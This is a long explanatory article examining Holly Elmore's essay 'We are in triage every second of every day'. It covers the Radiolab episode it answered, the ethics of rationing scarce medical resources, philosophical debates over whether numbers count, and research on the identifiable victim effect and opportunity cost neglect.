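# Holly Elmore's essay "We are in triage every second of every day"

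## What does the essay say, and what was it answering?

Holly Elmore posted *We are in triage every second of every day*, a short essay on rationing, on her blog on 26 August 2016. She was answering an episode of Radiolab, an American radio programme and podcast, about how medical staff decide whom to treat when they cannot treat everyone. Elmore argues that everyone faces the same decision whenever they spend money or time, and that people who admit this choose better. The essay later won a prize within the effective altruism movement and was included in its handbook.

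Elmore was then a doctoral student in evolutionary biology at Harvard who helped run effective altruism meetups. According to the Future of Life Institute's profile page *Holly Elmore*, she later founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a treaty to pause frontier AI development.

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others most with given resources. Much of their thinking relies on opportunity cost, the economists' term for the best alternative someone gives up by using a resource in one way. If a hospital gives its last tank of oxygen to one patient for the night, the opportunity cost is the most good the tank could have done for anyone else. Elmore uses neither term, but both ideas appear throughout the essay.

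### Triage and its rules

Triage means sorting patients by priority when there is not enough care for all. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and once referred to sorting farm produce. Aacharya, Gastmans and Denier (2011) note in *Emergency department triage* that people now use it almost only in health care. They list three conditions for triage in emergency practice: resources are at least modestly scarce, a health worker briefly assesses each patient, and that worker follows an established plan or set of criteria. Elmore extends the word to the rationing of any scarce resource, without requiring an assessment or a plan.

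There is no single accepted way to sort patients. Dominique-Jean Larrey, who became chief surgeon of Napoleon's army, introduced the sickest-first rule in about 1792. According to *Dominique-Jean Larrey (1766-1842)* (Turner and Shah, 2024), he began with "the most dangerously wounded" and made the lightly hurt wait, whatever their rank. Most emergency rooms still work this way, treating a heart attack before a cut hand. The rule does little harm as long as staff reach the others in time. When they cannot, a surgeon may spend six hours on a patient who then dies, and several other people may die because they had to wait.

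Utilitarian triage aims to save the most lives or the most years of life. These aims can favour different patients, since saving two people of 85 may add fewer years than saving one of 20. Meier (2022), in *Systemising triage*, found both aims among national guidelines for the COVID-19 pandemic. The Critical Care Society of Southern Africa wanted as many patients as possible to survive to hospital discharge and beyond, while the Canadian Medical Association also wanted to maximise how long patients would live after treatment. Counting years favours the young and people with few other illnesses. Elmore appeals to each aim in turn and does not choose between them.

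### The Radiolab episode

Radiolab's *Playing God* (2016) is dated 21 August, five days before the essay. Its hosts, Jad Abumrad and Robert Krulwich, talk with Sheri Fink, a New York Times reporter who trained as a doctor. Fink begins with her own experience of triage in 1999. She had just left medical school and was collecting information for a human rights organisation on the border of Kosovo and Macedonia. Doctors there put her at the door of a medical tent and had her decide which refugees could enter. She doesn't remember having any guidelines. She let in people who seemed to be having heart attacks or seizures and sent those with chronic or psychiatric conditions to another tent, where several of them died.

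The longest story concerns Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, which floodwater cut off after Hurricane Katrina in August 2005. Fink (2009) had already reconstructed the events in a magazine article that won a Pulitzer Prize. On the Tuesday, doctors agreed to evacuate newborn babies, pregnant women and intensive-care patients first, and patients with do-not-resuscitate orders last. Early on Wednesday the backup generators failed and the lifts stopped. Staff and relatives carried many of the more than 100 remaining patients down the stairs to a lobby, where nurses attached a number to each one. Patients marked 1 could sit up or walk and would leave first. Those marked 2 needed more help. Those marked 3 were very ill or had do-not-resuscitate orders, and would leave last. This nearly reversed Tuesday's plan, which had resembled Larrey's rule.

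A do-not-resuscitate order tells staff not to revive a patient whose heart or breathing has stopped. It does not mean that the patient is dying, but the doctor who proposed the policy told Fink that he had understood it that way and thought such patients had the "least to lose". Vera LeBlanc was 82 and recovering from cancer surgery, and her records had included such an order for more than a decade. Her son ignored the doctors and put her on an airboat.

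Many helicopters returned on Thursday. Fink concluded that at least 17 patients were injected that day with morphine, a sedative, or both. Some staff told her they had meant to hasten deaths. Anna Pou, a surgeon who had helped number the patients, denied killing anyone and said she had meant only to relieve pain and anxiety. One of the dead was Emmett Everett, a paraplegic man who weighed 380 pounds. He had eaten breakfast that morning and begged his nurse not to let the staff leave him behind. On air, Abumrad suggests that one could trace everything that followed to the decision to put the healthiest first.

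After a segment on public meetings in Maryland about rationing ventilators, the programme moves to Haiti and the case that prompted Elmore's essay. Nathalie LeBrun, a 38-year-old with severe heart failure, was on oxygen at an American field hospital in Port-au-Prince after the earthquake of January 2010. The hospital was short of bottled oxygen and the diesel that powered its oxygen machines. Patrick Kadilak, the nurse who managed the flow of patients, decided to take her off oxygen and send her to a Haitian hospital that was not thought to have any.

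Fink's (2010) original report for the public radio programme The World gives his reasoning more fully than Radiolab does. LeBrun's trouble probably came from a chronic heart problem, so she might need oxygen indefinitely. People injured in the earthquake needed it only during surgery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tank lasts ten hours and an operation takes two. One tank could then supply five operations, or it could supply LeBrun for ten hours, after which she would need another. Kadilak called the decision "essentially" a death sentence and took it to the head doctor, who agreed with it.

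Nobody told LeBrun that her oxygen would stop. A member of the disaster team later objected that LeBrun had known about the transfer. Fink replied, in an awards entry on the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors Face Ethical Decisions in Haiti* page, that she had never reported otherwise, and that LeBrun and her doctor had both confirmed on tape that LeBrun knew about the move but not about the oxygen. Fink rode with her in the ambulance and listened to her call for oxygen. At the Haitian hospital, an emergency doctor who had once taught Fink gave LeBrun drugs to draw the fluid off her lungs, and she survived. Fink then helped bring her to the United States for heart surgery, but doctors there found that she needed a transplant, and she died without one.

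Fink concludes on the programme, "let's not give up". There had been options for LeBrun after all, and Fink thinks having to look a patient in the eye pushes people to find them.

### Elmore's argument

Elmore says she liked the episode, but she first disagrees with its premise that triage is specific to disasters. She argues that everyone rations with every decision, because whatever they spend in one place is unavailable elsewhere. Fink had made a similar but narrower point about American hospitals in a 2013 interview with The World, where she described emergencies as a way to see "issues that are really with us all the time".

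Elmore then turns to LeBrun and grants nearly everything Fink says in LeBrun's favour. She agrees that LeBrun was delightful and deserved every chance, and that nobody should have to suffer heart failure. But for Elmore, who should get the oxygen depends on whether LeBrun deserved it more than the other people in the hospital who needed it, and she thinks LeBrun did not. She also thinks LeBrun's time alive did not matter more than the greater amount of time that careful use of the oxygen could give to others. Elmore asks who should have died in LeBrun's place, perhaps someone with many healthy years ahead, or two people whom the same oxygen would have saved.

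Elmore replies briefly to the charge of "playing God". If a person refuses to choose who gets oxygen, some patients still die, and the refusal affects which ones. Someone who accepts triage at least "has a chance to use their brain to improve the outcome". *Chance* is the right word, because conscious sorting can go badly when the people doing it rely on a poor measure. At Memorial, Pou and her colleagues had little or no training in triage, followed no particular protocol, and treated a do-not-resuscitate order as a forecast of death. Elmore does not discuss this risk, but her claim holds if she means only that deliberate choice allows for correction.

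Elmore next argues that a person's suffering is equally bad whether or not anyone witnesses it. Fink had met LeBrun but not the patients who stood to benefit from the oxygen. If she had met them, Elmore says, she would not have wanted them to die either. Elmore does not ask people to stop feeling more for those in front of them, and she calls Fink's feelings for LeBrun a key part of compassion. But she thinks it is shameful to let more people suffer and die than necessary because one cannot see past those feelings. Here she cites Paul Bloom, a psychologist who criticises empathy as a guide to moral decisions.

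The essay moves beyond the hospital only at the end. Elmore says that millions of people are dying of preventable causes, including poverty and tropical diseases that cost pennies per person per year to cure, and that money spent on home improvement or action figures could save some of them. "We are always in triage," she writes. She hopes that one day there will be enough to save everyone, but thinks it irresponsible to pretend in the meantime that no one is choosing.

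The argument rests on the factual premise that resources fall short of need, so every allocation leaves somebody out, and the moral premise that people out of sight count as much as people in view. A reader could accept the first premise but reject the second, believing that a nurse owes more to the patient in the bed than to a stranger.

### Is the essay accurate?

Elmore retells the programme from a listener's memory, and she gets several things wrong. She writes that the doctor at the Haitian hospital brought LeBrun through the crisis without supplemental oxygen. In the Radiolab transcript, the doctor finds a tank with a little oxygen left, and Fink also mentions a tank in the earlier report. The mistake weakens Elmore's own case, because if drugs alone had been enough, Fink would have had a better reason to say that nobody needed to choose. The actual rescue used some of the scarce oxygen.

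She also writes that no one involved in the deaths at Memorial "was ever charged". On the programme, Fink says only that nobody was convicted. State agents arrested Pou and two nurses in July 2006, and NPR's *Jury Sides with Doctor in Katrina Mercy Killings* (2007) describes the three as "arrested and charged". Fink explains on her website that a grand jury then declined to indict Pou and that her case never went to trial.

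Elmore overstates her main complaint, that the episode nowhere discusses the people who benefit from triage. Kadilak says on air that he has to look at "the greater good" that his team can provide with what it has, and Fink explains that the hospital was there to do surgery and needed oxygen for it. The hosts also challenge Fink. Abumrad asks whether things would have been different if LeBrun had not been such a nice person. Simon Adler, a producer, objects that compassion leads people to care about some more than others, and so to hurt the others. Fink accepts that without a system people may choose on unfair grounds. Krulwich tells her that she keeps steering away from the subject when it gets tough, which is close to Elmore's own criticism of her. Elmore also hears the programme blaming those who have to choose, but Abumrad says explicitly that one cannot fault the staff for taking LeBrun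 off oxygen.

These slips make the essay less reliable as a review of *Playing God*, but they barely affect its argument. The argument depends on two premises, that the shortage was real and that the patients competing for what was available were of equal worth. The reporting supports the first, and no detail of the story could settle the second.

A more important omission is the difference between withdrawing treatment and withholding it. Elmore compares LeBrun with the other patients as if all of them were waiting in the same line, but LeBrun already had the oxygen and the staff took it away. In *Repeat Triage in Disaster Relief*, Eyal, Firth and colleagues (2012) draw on the experience of medical volunteers in Haiti after the same earthquake. They call sorting new arrivals "initial triage" and choosing between a patient already in care and someone who has yet to arrive "repeat triage".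 In repeat triage, they would give the existing patient moderate but not absolute priority, because staff know that patient's outlook better and the patient has come to trust them. Withdrawing treatment from someone who has not consented may also count as doing harm, whereas withholding it from a newcomer is a failure to help. On this view, LeBrun had a somewhat stronger claim than a stranger in equal need, though enough short operations might still have outweighed it.

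Nobody says how many operations there were. Elmore is right that the programme doesn't try to count the people the decision saved, and Fink's earlier report has no figure either. But Elmore doesn't offer a figure herself, and when she refers to the greater amount of time the oxygen could give others, she is trusting Kadilak's estimate. That estimate was reasonable for a nurse with a failing oxygen supply and a full ward, but it was uncertain. When Fink returned to the Haitian hospital on 23 February, six weeks after the earthquake, she found LeBrun stable without oxygen.

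## Is every use of money or time really triage?

Because Elmore counts all rationing as triage, her title is almost true by definition. But the word usually implies more than scarcity. A nurse who sorts patients answers for the result and is supposed to bring as many through as possible, and Elmore wants her readers to feel answerable in something like the same way. That takes several premises, not all of which she states:

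1. Money, time and supplies are limited, so whatever a person spends on one thing is unavailable for anything else.
2. Some of the uses people pass up would save lives or prevent serious suffering, and people can find out which.
3. People are responsible for what they pass up, even if they never thought of it as a choice.
4. A person's life and suffering matter equally whether or not the chooser has met them.
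5. When people have about as much to lose as each other, it is better to save more of them, or more years of their lives.
6. No personal tie, right or interest entitles someone to choose a use that does less good.

Premise 1 alone shows that every use of resources has an opportunity cost, which hardly anyone disputes. Adding premises 2 and 3 gives a stronger conclusion, that people are responsible for the good they forgo. All six premises are needed to show that people ought to allocate their resources to do the most good.

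Elmore takes premise 1 as given and argues briefly for premises 2, 3 and 4. Her case for premise 5 is little more than a question about who should have died in LeBrun's place. She never states premise 6, and it isn't clear that she holds it. She asks for much less than the most good possible when she writes about money "you won't even miss", but she comes close to asking for the most good possible when she says that it is shameful to let more people die than necessary.

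An earlier essay used the same analogy and did ask for all of a person's money and time. *On triage*, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours posted in 2012, is an edited version of an essay from Brian Tomasik's website on reducing suffering. It describes a military doctor with a bag of pain medicine who finds hundreds of soldiers in severe pain, half an hour before help can arrive. He treats five men, then sits down with a comic book because he has already done some good. The post compares him to anyone who is content with "at least doing something", and says the only difference is that the results of ordinary choices are less immediate and tangible. But the doctor is also on duty, and his emergency ends in thirty minutes. Someone who applied the same standard to helping the world's poor could never stop to rest.

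### An example with oxygen

Suppose a field hospital has 60 hours of oxygen and expects a delivery in 60 hours. All the numbers in this example are invented. One patient with chronic heart failure needs all of the oxygen. With it, she has a 90% chance of surviving until the delivery and recovering enough to leave. Without it, she has a 20% chance. The same supply would cover ten six-hour operations, each of which would cut a patient's risk of death from 30% to 10%.

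Giving her the oxygen saves 0.7 of a life on average, because it raises her chance of survival by 70 percentage points. The ten operations save two lives on average (10 × 0.2). The opportunity cost of treating her is therefore two lives, so surgery is the better choice under premise 5.

Now suppose that only three people need operations. Surgery would save 0.6 of a life on average, slightly less than treating the woman with heart failure would. But if she could expect to live two more years and each surgical patient thirty, treating her would save 1.4 years on average and surgery would save 18. Elmore never chooses between counting lives and counting years, so her argument doesn't settle the case. The three operations would also use only 18 hours of oxygen, leaving 42 of the 60 hours the woman needs. The staff might do better to look for another 18 hours' supply than to debate who should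 get the oxygen.

### Duties, ties and the right to do less

A nurse on shift has a duty to a defined group of patients, and the oxygen isn't his. If Kadilak had given it to a cousin, he would have abused his position. Someone who buys her brother a birthday present has not abused anything, even if the money could have done more good elsewhere. Premise 6 doesn't account for this difference.

In *Risky Giving*, the philosopher Pummer explains two ideas that many people use to limit the duty to do good. A moral option permits someone to do less than the best, as when a person keeps a kidney that a stranger needs. A moral constraint forbids some ways of achieving the best, such as stealing a kidney to give to someone else. Many people also think that killing is worse than letting die. In Pummer's example, it is wrong to leave a child to drown, but worse to pull a child off her tricycle and drown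 her, even though the outcome is the same. Elmore doesn't need to deny this, because she writes about letting people die, and a shopper who could have prevented a death can be responsible for it without having killed anyone.

The best-known argument against relying on these limits comes from *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), published more than forty years before Elmore's essay. Writing about the nine million refugees from East Bengal who lacked food, shelter and medical care, Singer argued that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He also offered a weaker principle, which applies only when people can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant. In his example, a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, since muddy clothes are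 insignificant next to a death.

The man at the pond has no job there and no tie to the child, so a duty to rescue doesn't depend on a role like Kadilak's. Singer adds that distance makes no moral difference in itself, though a helper may sometimes know better what people nearby need. The fact that others could act is no excuse either. If everyone gave £5, the refugees would have enough, but Singer says it follows that nobody has to give more than £5 only if everyone really does give that much.

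Elmore needs only Singer's weaker principle to criticise spending on action figures. The stronger one requires far more of people. Singer accepts that, with the world as it is, people ought to be "working full time to relieve great suffering", and he sees this as a criticism of ordinary standards, not of his argument. But Pummer points out that the pond case doesn't commit anyone to that conclusion. A reader can agree that the man must ruin his clothes and still think a large sacrifice, or a loss to his family, would matter enough to justify refusing. The pond case supports a responsibility to rescue people when the sacrifice is small, but it doesn't establish premise 6.

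Giving also differs from wading into a pond because aid can make some people worse off. Pummer cites the philosopher Leif Wenar, who warns that aid can strengthen corrupt officials or draw people away from work that supports them. To show why it matters who bears such risks, Pummer imagines two drugs that doctors can deliver only through the water supply. In both cases, 100 people have an illness that they have a 20% chance of surviving untreated. Drug X raises that chance to 80%, taking into account a side effect that may kill some of them. Drug Y raises it to 90%, but 100 healthy people also drink the water, and each has a 10% chance of dying from it.

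On average, each drug leaves 60 more people alive. Many people find drug Y harder to justify because the healthy bear a risk and gain nothing, though the two drugs would be equal under a rule that counted only survivors. Pummer thinks that giving to the best-supported charities, such as those that distribute mosquito nets, is more like using drug X, since the people exposed to the risks mostly stand to benefit. If he is right, concern about harm doesn't justify keeping the money, but it is still a reason to judge a charity by more than the number of lives it saves on balance.

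### Do the numbers count?

Unlike most people, the philosopher John Taurek questioned whether a nurse should save several patients instead of one. His example has the same structure as the oxygen case. As *Yeah, the numbers should count* retells it, a full dose of a drug can save either a man called David or five other people. Taurek denied that anyone is required to save the five simply because there are more of them. He argued that nobody suffers five deaths. Taurek (1977) made the same point about pain in *Should the numbers count?*, writing that many people's minor headaches do "not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine".

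Taurek also argued from partiality that if a person may save a friend instead of three strangers, it can't be wrong to save one stranger instead of three others. An obvious answer is that friendship makes the difference. In *Saving the Many or the Few*, Pummer (2022) considers whether weaker connections might count too, such as waving to someone on the way to work or feeling empathy for one person. He leaves open what to do when one drowning stranger is looking into your eyes and three others are drowning far away. Fink faced a similar situation in the ambulance with LeBrun. But Pummer notes that donors usually have only impersonal information, such as that one charity saves one life for a given sum and another saves three. They have no connection to the one person that could justify favouring that person.

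Another argument for Taurek's side is that saving one person instead of three wrongs nobody. None of the three can complain, because a coin toss between any one of them and the person saved would have been fair. Pummer replies that each of the three can complain that the rescuer let three people die to save someone else, but would not let one die to save them.

Some philosophers take a middle position and add up harms only when they are similar in size. On this view, a rescuer must save many lives rather than one, but no number of headaches outweighs a death. Elmore's hospital case meets this condition because patients on both sides could die. It is less clear whether a donor can add up the harms when choosing between saving one life and curing thousands of mild infections. Pummer describes a problem for the view. Suppose that intense pain is similar to moderate pain, and moderate pain to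 mild pain, but intense and mild pain are too different to add up. A rescuer would then have to help many people in moderate pain over one in intense pain, and many more in mild pain over those in moderate pain, yet help the one in intense pain over those in mild pain. Defenders can reply that the right choice changes when all three options are available.

The philosopher Derek Parfit answered Taurek by appealing to equality: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. He compares the dispute to one between voting rules. Under majority rule the larger group wins, while unanimity rule gives everyone a veto, so a large group cannot outvote even one person. Swapping two voters' names never changes the result under either rule, so both treat people as equals. To conclude that numbers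 count, Parfit also needs the principle that one more person's interests can break a tie, which Taurek can reject. Muñoz suspects that no neutral argument will settle the matter.

So premise 5 rests on a moral judgement that most ethicists share but cannot prove to someone who rejects it. Rejecting that judgement helps the private spender less than one might expect. As Muñoz reads him, Taurek still thinks that people must save someone when they can do so with little sacrifice, and that they may not let anyone die needlessly. He would allow Kadilak to keep LeBrun on oxygen, but not to leave a tank unused while she suffocated.

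### Is the supply really fixed?

A commenter on the essay, "rlb", objected to premise 1, arguing that triage depends on a fantasy that one person's gain must be another's loss. In rlb's view, the doctor who treated LeBrun took nothing from anyone, because he might otherwise have spent the time on a cigarette break, and he learned a technique that could save oxygen in future. rlb accepts triage as a last resort but thinks that people who turn to it too soon stop looking for other solutions. The comment repeats Elmore's mistake about LeBrun's oxygen, but the same field hospital provides better evidence for the objection.

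Fink reports that a few days after LeBrun left, a 15-year-old boy arrived who had a similar heart condition and critically needed oxygen. Supplies were still uncertain, but a new medical team had taken over. One of its doctors, Ara Feinstein, said the discussion always centred on getting more resources rather than on cutting back. The team persuaded an air ambulance company to fly the boy to Florida, where he had heart surgery on 9 February. His surgeon thought he might recover fully and no longer need oxygen. A flight might not have helped LeBrun as much, because she turned out to need a transplant, but the first team didn't know that when it gave up on her.

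At Memorial, assuming a fixed supply may have had worse consequences. Fink says on Radiolab that helicopter crews finally turned their attention to the hospital just as the injections took place. Staff who expected no more help had reason to think the sickest patients would never leave.

Elmore could reply that looking for more supplies uses scarce effort too. A doctor who spends the afternoon phoning air ambulance companies is not treating patients, and the plane and the operating theatre could have gone to someone else. Searching is therefore one of the options, and people should choose it when it is likely to achieve more than the others. Somebody still has to decide who gets tonight's oxygen while the search goes on. With this reply, Elmore could defend premise 1 for any given moment, but she would be conceding that the commenter has found a real way for triage to go wrong. Because more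 supplies may arrive, staff also have a reason to prefer decisions they can reverse. A doctor could put LeBrun back on oxygen when a tank turned up, but nobody could undo the deaths at Memorial when the helicopters came.

### Is it unfair to choose?

Letting circumstances decide who gets help doesn't make the choice fair. Some people object to choosing at all, and would prefer to help whoever asks or to treat patients in the order they arrive. But a person who gives only to people who ask on the street has selected those who can reach that street, and a hospital that treats the first to arrive favours people who live nearby or fall ill early.

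The public meetings in Maryland, which Radiolab covered, show how people respond when they have to choose a rule. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) reports on 15 half-day forums held with 324 people between 2012 and 2014. Members of the public met separately from health and disaster workers. All participants imagined an influenza pandemic with too few ventilators and discussed six ways to share them out. Members of the public tended to look first for a way to avoid the choice, asking whether someone could build more ventilators or whether patients could take turns.

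When the researchers asked which principle should come first, 38% chose prioritizing those likely to live longest after recovery, and 31% chose those most likely to survive the current illness. Only 1% chose a lottery, and 82% said a lottery should rarely or never decide. On Radiolab, Fink says many participants wanted to start with the patients most likely to survive, then choose randomly among those with similar prospects. The two accounts are compatible, since someone can reject a lottery as the main rule and accept it as a tie-break.

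Participants found it harder to approve of taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another. After discussion, 63% thought staff should sometimes do this, 22% did not and 15% were unsure. About half of those who answered both before and after the discussion had changed their minds. Biddison and colleagues also found that Black participants were less likely than white participants to favour saving the most years of life, and more likely to favour first come, first served, but the sample was not random and was too small for firm comparisons between ethnic groups. Some participants expected any system to repeat existing unfairness. One said there was no point in discussing first come, first served, because people without insurance wouldn't get a ventilator anyway.

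The disability activist Alice Wong had a similar worry about who does the choosing. In *I'm Disabled and Need a Ventilator to Live*, Wong (2020) imagined a doctor reading her chart during the COVID-19 pandemic, looking at her and deciding that she was a waste of resources. She rejected "quality of life" as a standard because it assumes that a good life is one without disability or pain. She quoted the philosopher Joseph Stramondo, who points to evidence that disabled people rate their own lives much higher than others rate them. She also asked why disabled doctors and philosophers had so little part in the debate.

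Wong was objecting to the standards that people use and to who gets to set them, so saying that everyone is always choosing doesn't answer her. A doctor who misjudges what a disabled patient's life is worth will sort patients badly, however consciously he does it. *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic* partly answers her by rejecting judgements about quality of life, but it defends using medical evidence to save more lives and more years of life. That would rule out the doctor Wong imagined. It would not fully protect people whose disabilities do shorten their lives or reduce their chances of surviving an illness, and counting years puts them at a particular disadvantage.

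Wong also feared that a hospital might take her ventilator and give it to someone with a better chance. Reynolds, Guidry-Grimes and Savin (2020), in *Against Personal Ventilator Reallocation*, argue that hospitals should never do this, because a long-term user needs the machine to live and experiences it as part of her body. Taking it is therefore closer to taking a body part than to reassigning equipment. If they are right, some scarce resources should not be triaged, however many people they could save. Singer's principle would not require Wong to give up her ventilator to save one stranger, because her life is of comparable importance. But if the machine could keep two strangers alive, one after the other, through short illnesses, a rule of saving the most lives would require taking it from her.

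## How has the essay been received, and what does it do to its readers?

Effective altruists have valued the essay mainly for its metaphor, and they use it to introduce newcomers to their movement. In 2022 it won $500 in the First Decade Review, a vote on the best writing from the first ten years of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of them publish and discuss ideas.

### The vote and the handbook

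The EA Forum ran the review in three stages. From 1 December 2021, users voted for posts written before 2021 that they thought valuable, and one positive vote was enough to nominate a post. They then wrote reviews explaining how a post had been useful and how its author could improve it. Posts without a review dropped out. In the final round, which ended on 1 February 2022, each user could cast one weighted vote per post. Only people who had opened an account before December 2021 could take part, and nobody could vote on their own work. A commenter who looked briefly at the published scores thought the organisers had given double weight to votes from users with more than 1,000 karma, the points members earn when others like their contributions.

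The prize therefore shows what established members found useful, not whether the argument is sound. Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* also won a share of the $10,000 for authors, but it came last among the winners. One reader joked that someone should send Singer, as a promising author, a free book about effective altruism.

The organisers also paid for good reviews, including one of Elmore's essay. The reviewer often heard people object that it isn't fair to choose whom to help, and thought the triage metaphor was a simple enough answer to use with the public. But the reviewer suspected the essay might be just as strong without its central story, and proposed a short version containing only the first full paragraph and the last four. Another reader disagreed, saying that writing in the movement is sometimes too abstract and that most people would find the argument more powerful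 with the story.

Cutting the story would remove most of Elmore's mistakes about *Playing God*, but also most of what she says about LeBrun, whose case shows how triage harms the people given the lowest priority. Someone who read only the short version could accept the metaphor without having to picture anyone losing their oxygen.

The effective altruism movement's handbook similarly quotes a part of the essay that doesn't mention a hospital. Its first chapter, *The effectiveness mindset*, opens with the essay's final paragraph and lists the whole essay as a reading under "On tradeoffs", where it still appeared in March 2026. Local groups have borrowed from the chapter for their own courses, and EA Bristol put the same paragraph at the top of one of its session pages. The academic book *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (Schubert and Caviola, 2024) quotes the essay's title in a chapter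 on why people resist setting priorities when they give.

### Feeling and shame

Elmore strongly criticises people who let others die because of their feelings for one patient. She writes of "great shame", and says the programme's concern for the consciences of those who have to choose is selfish.

Paul Bloom, whom Elmore cites against "narrow empathy", uses *empathy* to mean feeling what someone else feels. He compares it to a spotlight because it picks out one person, usually somebody nearby or appealing. It also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people suffering, since nobody can feel the pain of a thousand people a thousand times as strongly as the pain of one. Bloom recommends compassion instead, by which he means caring about people and wanting to help them without having to share their feelings. Elmore agrees that empathy works like a spotlight, but she doesn't separate it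 so sharply from compassion. She thinks Fink's feelings should have made her aware of how much was at stake for the other patients too.

Schubert and Caviola take much the same position, writing that we should "reorient our empathy, not reduce it". But they explain the resistance to triage more generously than Elmore does. They draw on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who distinguishes sacred values, such as human life, from secular ones, such as an evening at the theatre. People routinely trade secular values against each other but find it offensive to weigh a life against money, even when the money could save more lives elsewhere. On this account, people refuse to choose because lives matter so much to them. If that is right, shame is an odd response to someone like Fink, who already cares about the right thing and needs to be shown who else is affected.

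New readers have left mostly favourable comments under the handbook chapter. One quoted the line about pretending there is no choice and added, "I love this!" Another quoted the sentence about shame and concluded, "I really need an effective mindset". That sentence isn't in the handbook's extract, so this reader had evidently gone on to the essay.

Other readers were less comfortable. One quoted part of the closing paragraph and asked, "How to not produce overthinking?" Another had always believed that everyone deserves help, and now had to accept that helping 98 people might mean not reaching the other two. This reader called that "a hard pill to swallow" but decided that the discomfort was probably a sign of learning something important. It might be, but people also feel discomfort when an argument has left something out. Elmore's picture is also harsher than the reader's, because most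 of the people a donor could help will go without that donor's help.

### Do people give more to someone they can picture?

Psychologists have studied a tendency much like the one Elmore criticises, the identifiable victim effect, in which people reportedly give more to one named person than to many anonymous ones. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) also tested what happens when people learn about the effect, so their work is unusually relevant to an essay that tries to correct it.

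The researchers paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to give any of the money to the charity Save the Children. Some letters contained statistics about hunger in Africa, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Others had a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. In the first experiment, with 121 participants, half first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. Its example was "Baby Jessica", a child who fell down a well in Texas, for whom the public sent more than $700,000.

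| Average donation | Letter about Rokia | Letter with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| After the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave Rokia less than half as much. The small rise in giving among people who saw the statistics could easily have been due to chance.

Small and colleagues wondered whether participants had taken the lesson as a hint that people give too much to individuals. In a second experiment, with 99 people, they reworded the lesson for half the group to say that people react less strongly to statistics, and found no difference between the two wordings. In a third, with 159 people, they added the statistics to Rokia's letter. Donations to her fell from $2.38 to $1.43, which was not reliably more than the $1.14 that people gave after seeing the statistics alone. In the last experiment,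 with 165 people, participants who had just done arithmetic problems gave Rokia less than those who had just answered questions about their feelings. Neither task changed what people gave in response to the statistics.

These results would be awkward for Elmore, because her essay is a longer and angrier version of the lesson, and the lesson made people less generous. Small and colleagues suggest that favouring identifiable victims might be a "second best" arrangement, because people might give less altogether without an identifiable victim to respond to. They add that their experiments show that people were inconsistent, but can't show which amount was right.

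Later researchers have struggled to find the effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) ran a preregistered replication in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, which FORRT's replication database lists as failed on its *Sympathy and callousness* page. The estimated effect was zero, and given the margin of error, identification could explain at most about 0.3% of the variation in donations. Since participants didn't favor Rokia to begin with, a lesson had no such preference to correct. The two studies are not a perfect match, however, because Maier and colleagues asked about hypothetical donations, while the original participants gave real money.

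Other studies have had similar results. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated a different well-known experiment with 2,003 Americans. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* page, it found no difference in willingness to contribute between one identified victim and one unidentified victim. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) describes two studies, with about 2,000 people in total, that found no advantage for appeals about one person over appeals about many.

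The experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) may help explain the confusion. Identifying a child made participants more emotional in all three studies that measured emotion, but no more willing to donate in any of the four that measured willingness. In one of those four, a personal letter from a child's parents made participants less willing to donate.

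The research no longer gives much support to the idea that donors reliably favour a named stranger over a crowd. It also gives less reason to fear that an essay like Elmore's will make readers stingier, since the best evidence for that came from the same experiments. But it doesn't show that Elmore is wrong about Fink. Seeing a photograph in an appeal is very different from riding in an ambulance with someone who is calling for oxygen, and Fink did a great deal for LeBrun afterwards.

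### Do people forget what else their money could do?

Elmore ends by saying that pretending there is no choice "only makes our decisions worse". Research on opportunity costs comes closer to testing this. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (2009), Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues asked 150 students to imagine that they could spend $14.99 on a DVD they had long wanted. Half could choose between buying it and not buying it. The other half had the same options, but with a reminder that not buying it meant keeping the $14.99 for other purchases. The share who said they would buy the DVD was 75% without the reminder and 55% with it.

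Something similar happened with real money. The researchers paid 88 students $10 each and had them buy either a $10 insulated mug or a $3.99 ceramic one. When they pointed out in the description that the cheaper mug would leave $6.01 for something else, the share choosing it rose from 40% to 60%.

Thinking harder didn't solve the problem. In another experiment, some students listed the advantages and disadvantages of a $1,000 stereo and a $700 one before choosing, and only 13% mentioned anything else they could buy with the difference. When the researchers told other students that the cheaper stereo would leave them $300 in cash, 30% did.

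The effect has held up better than the identifiable victim effect, though it is smaller than it first appeared. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, combined 39 experiments totalling 14,005 observations. On their average estimate, if half of a group would buy something without a reminder, about 40% would buy it with one. Leaving out the original experiments, which had unusually large effects, raises that to about 43%. Larger experiments also tended to show smaller effects. Only one included paper dealt with donations, so Maguire and colleagues advise caution about the donation result.

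Schubert and Caviola suspect that people neglect opportunity costs even more when they give than when they shop. Car buyers compare several cars, but people who see a friend's fundraiser usually decide only whether to give to it. People on a battlefield can also see who dies when a doctor chooses badly, while a donor who picks a weaker charity doesn't see who dies as a result. Their explanation is plausible, but there are too few experiments on donations to confirm it.

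The evidence partly supports Elmore. People do overlook what else they could do with their money, and a brief reminder can change some of their choices. But the experiments test whether people forget alternatives, not whether they pretend the alternatives don't exist. They also don't show that people choose better once reminded. When students in the stereo experiment thought about what else $300 could buy, they mentioned CDs and clothes. A reminder that money has other uses can persuade someone to keep it as easily as to give it away.

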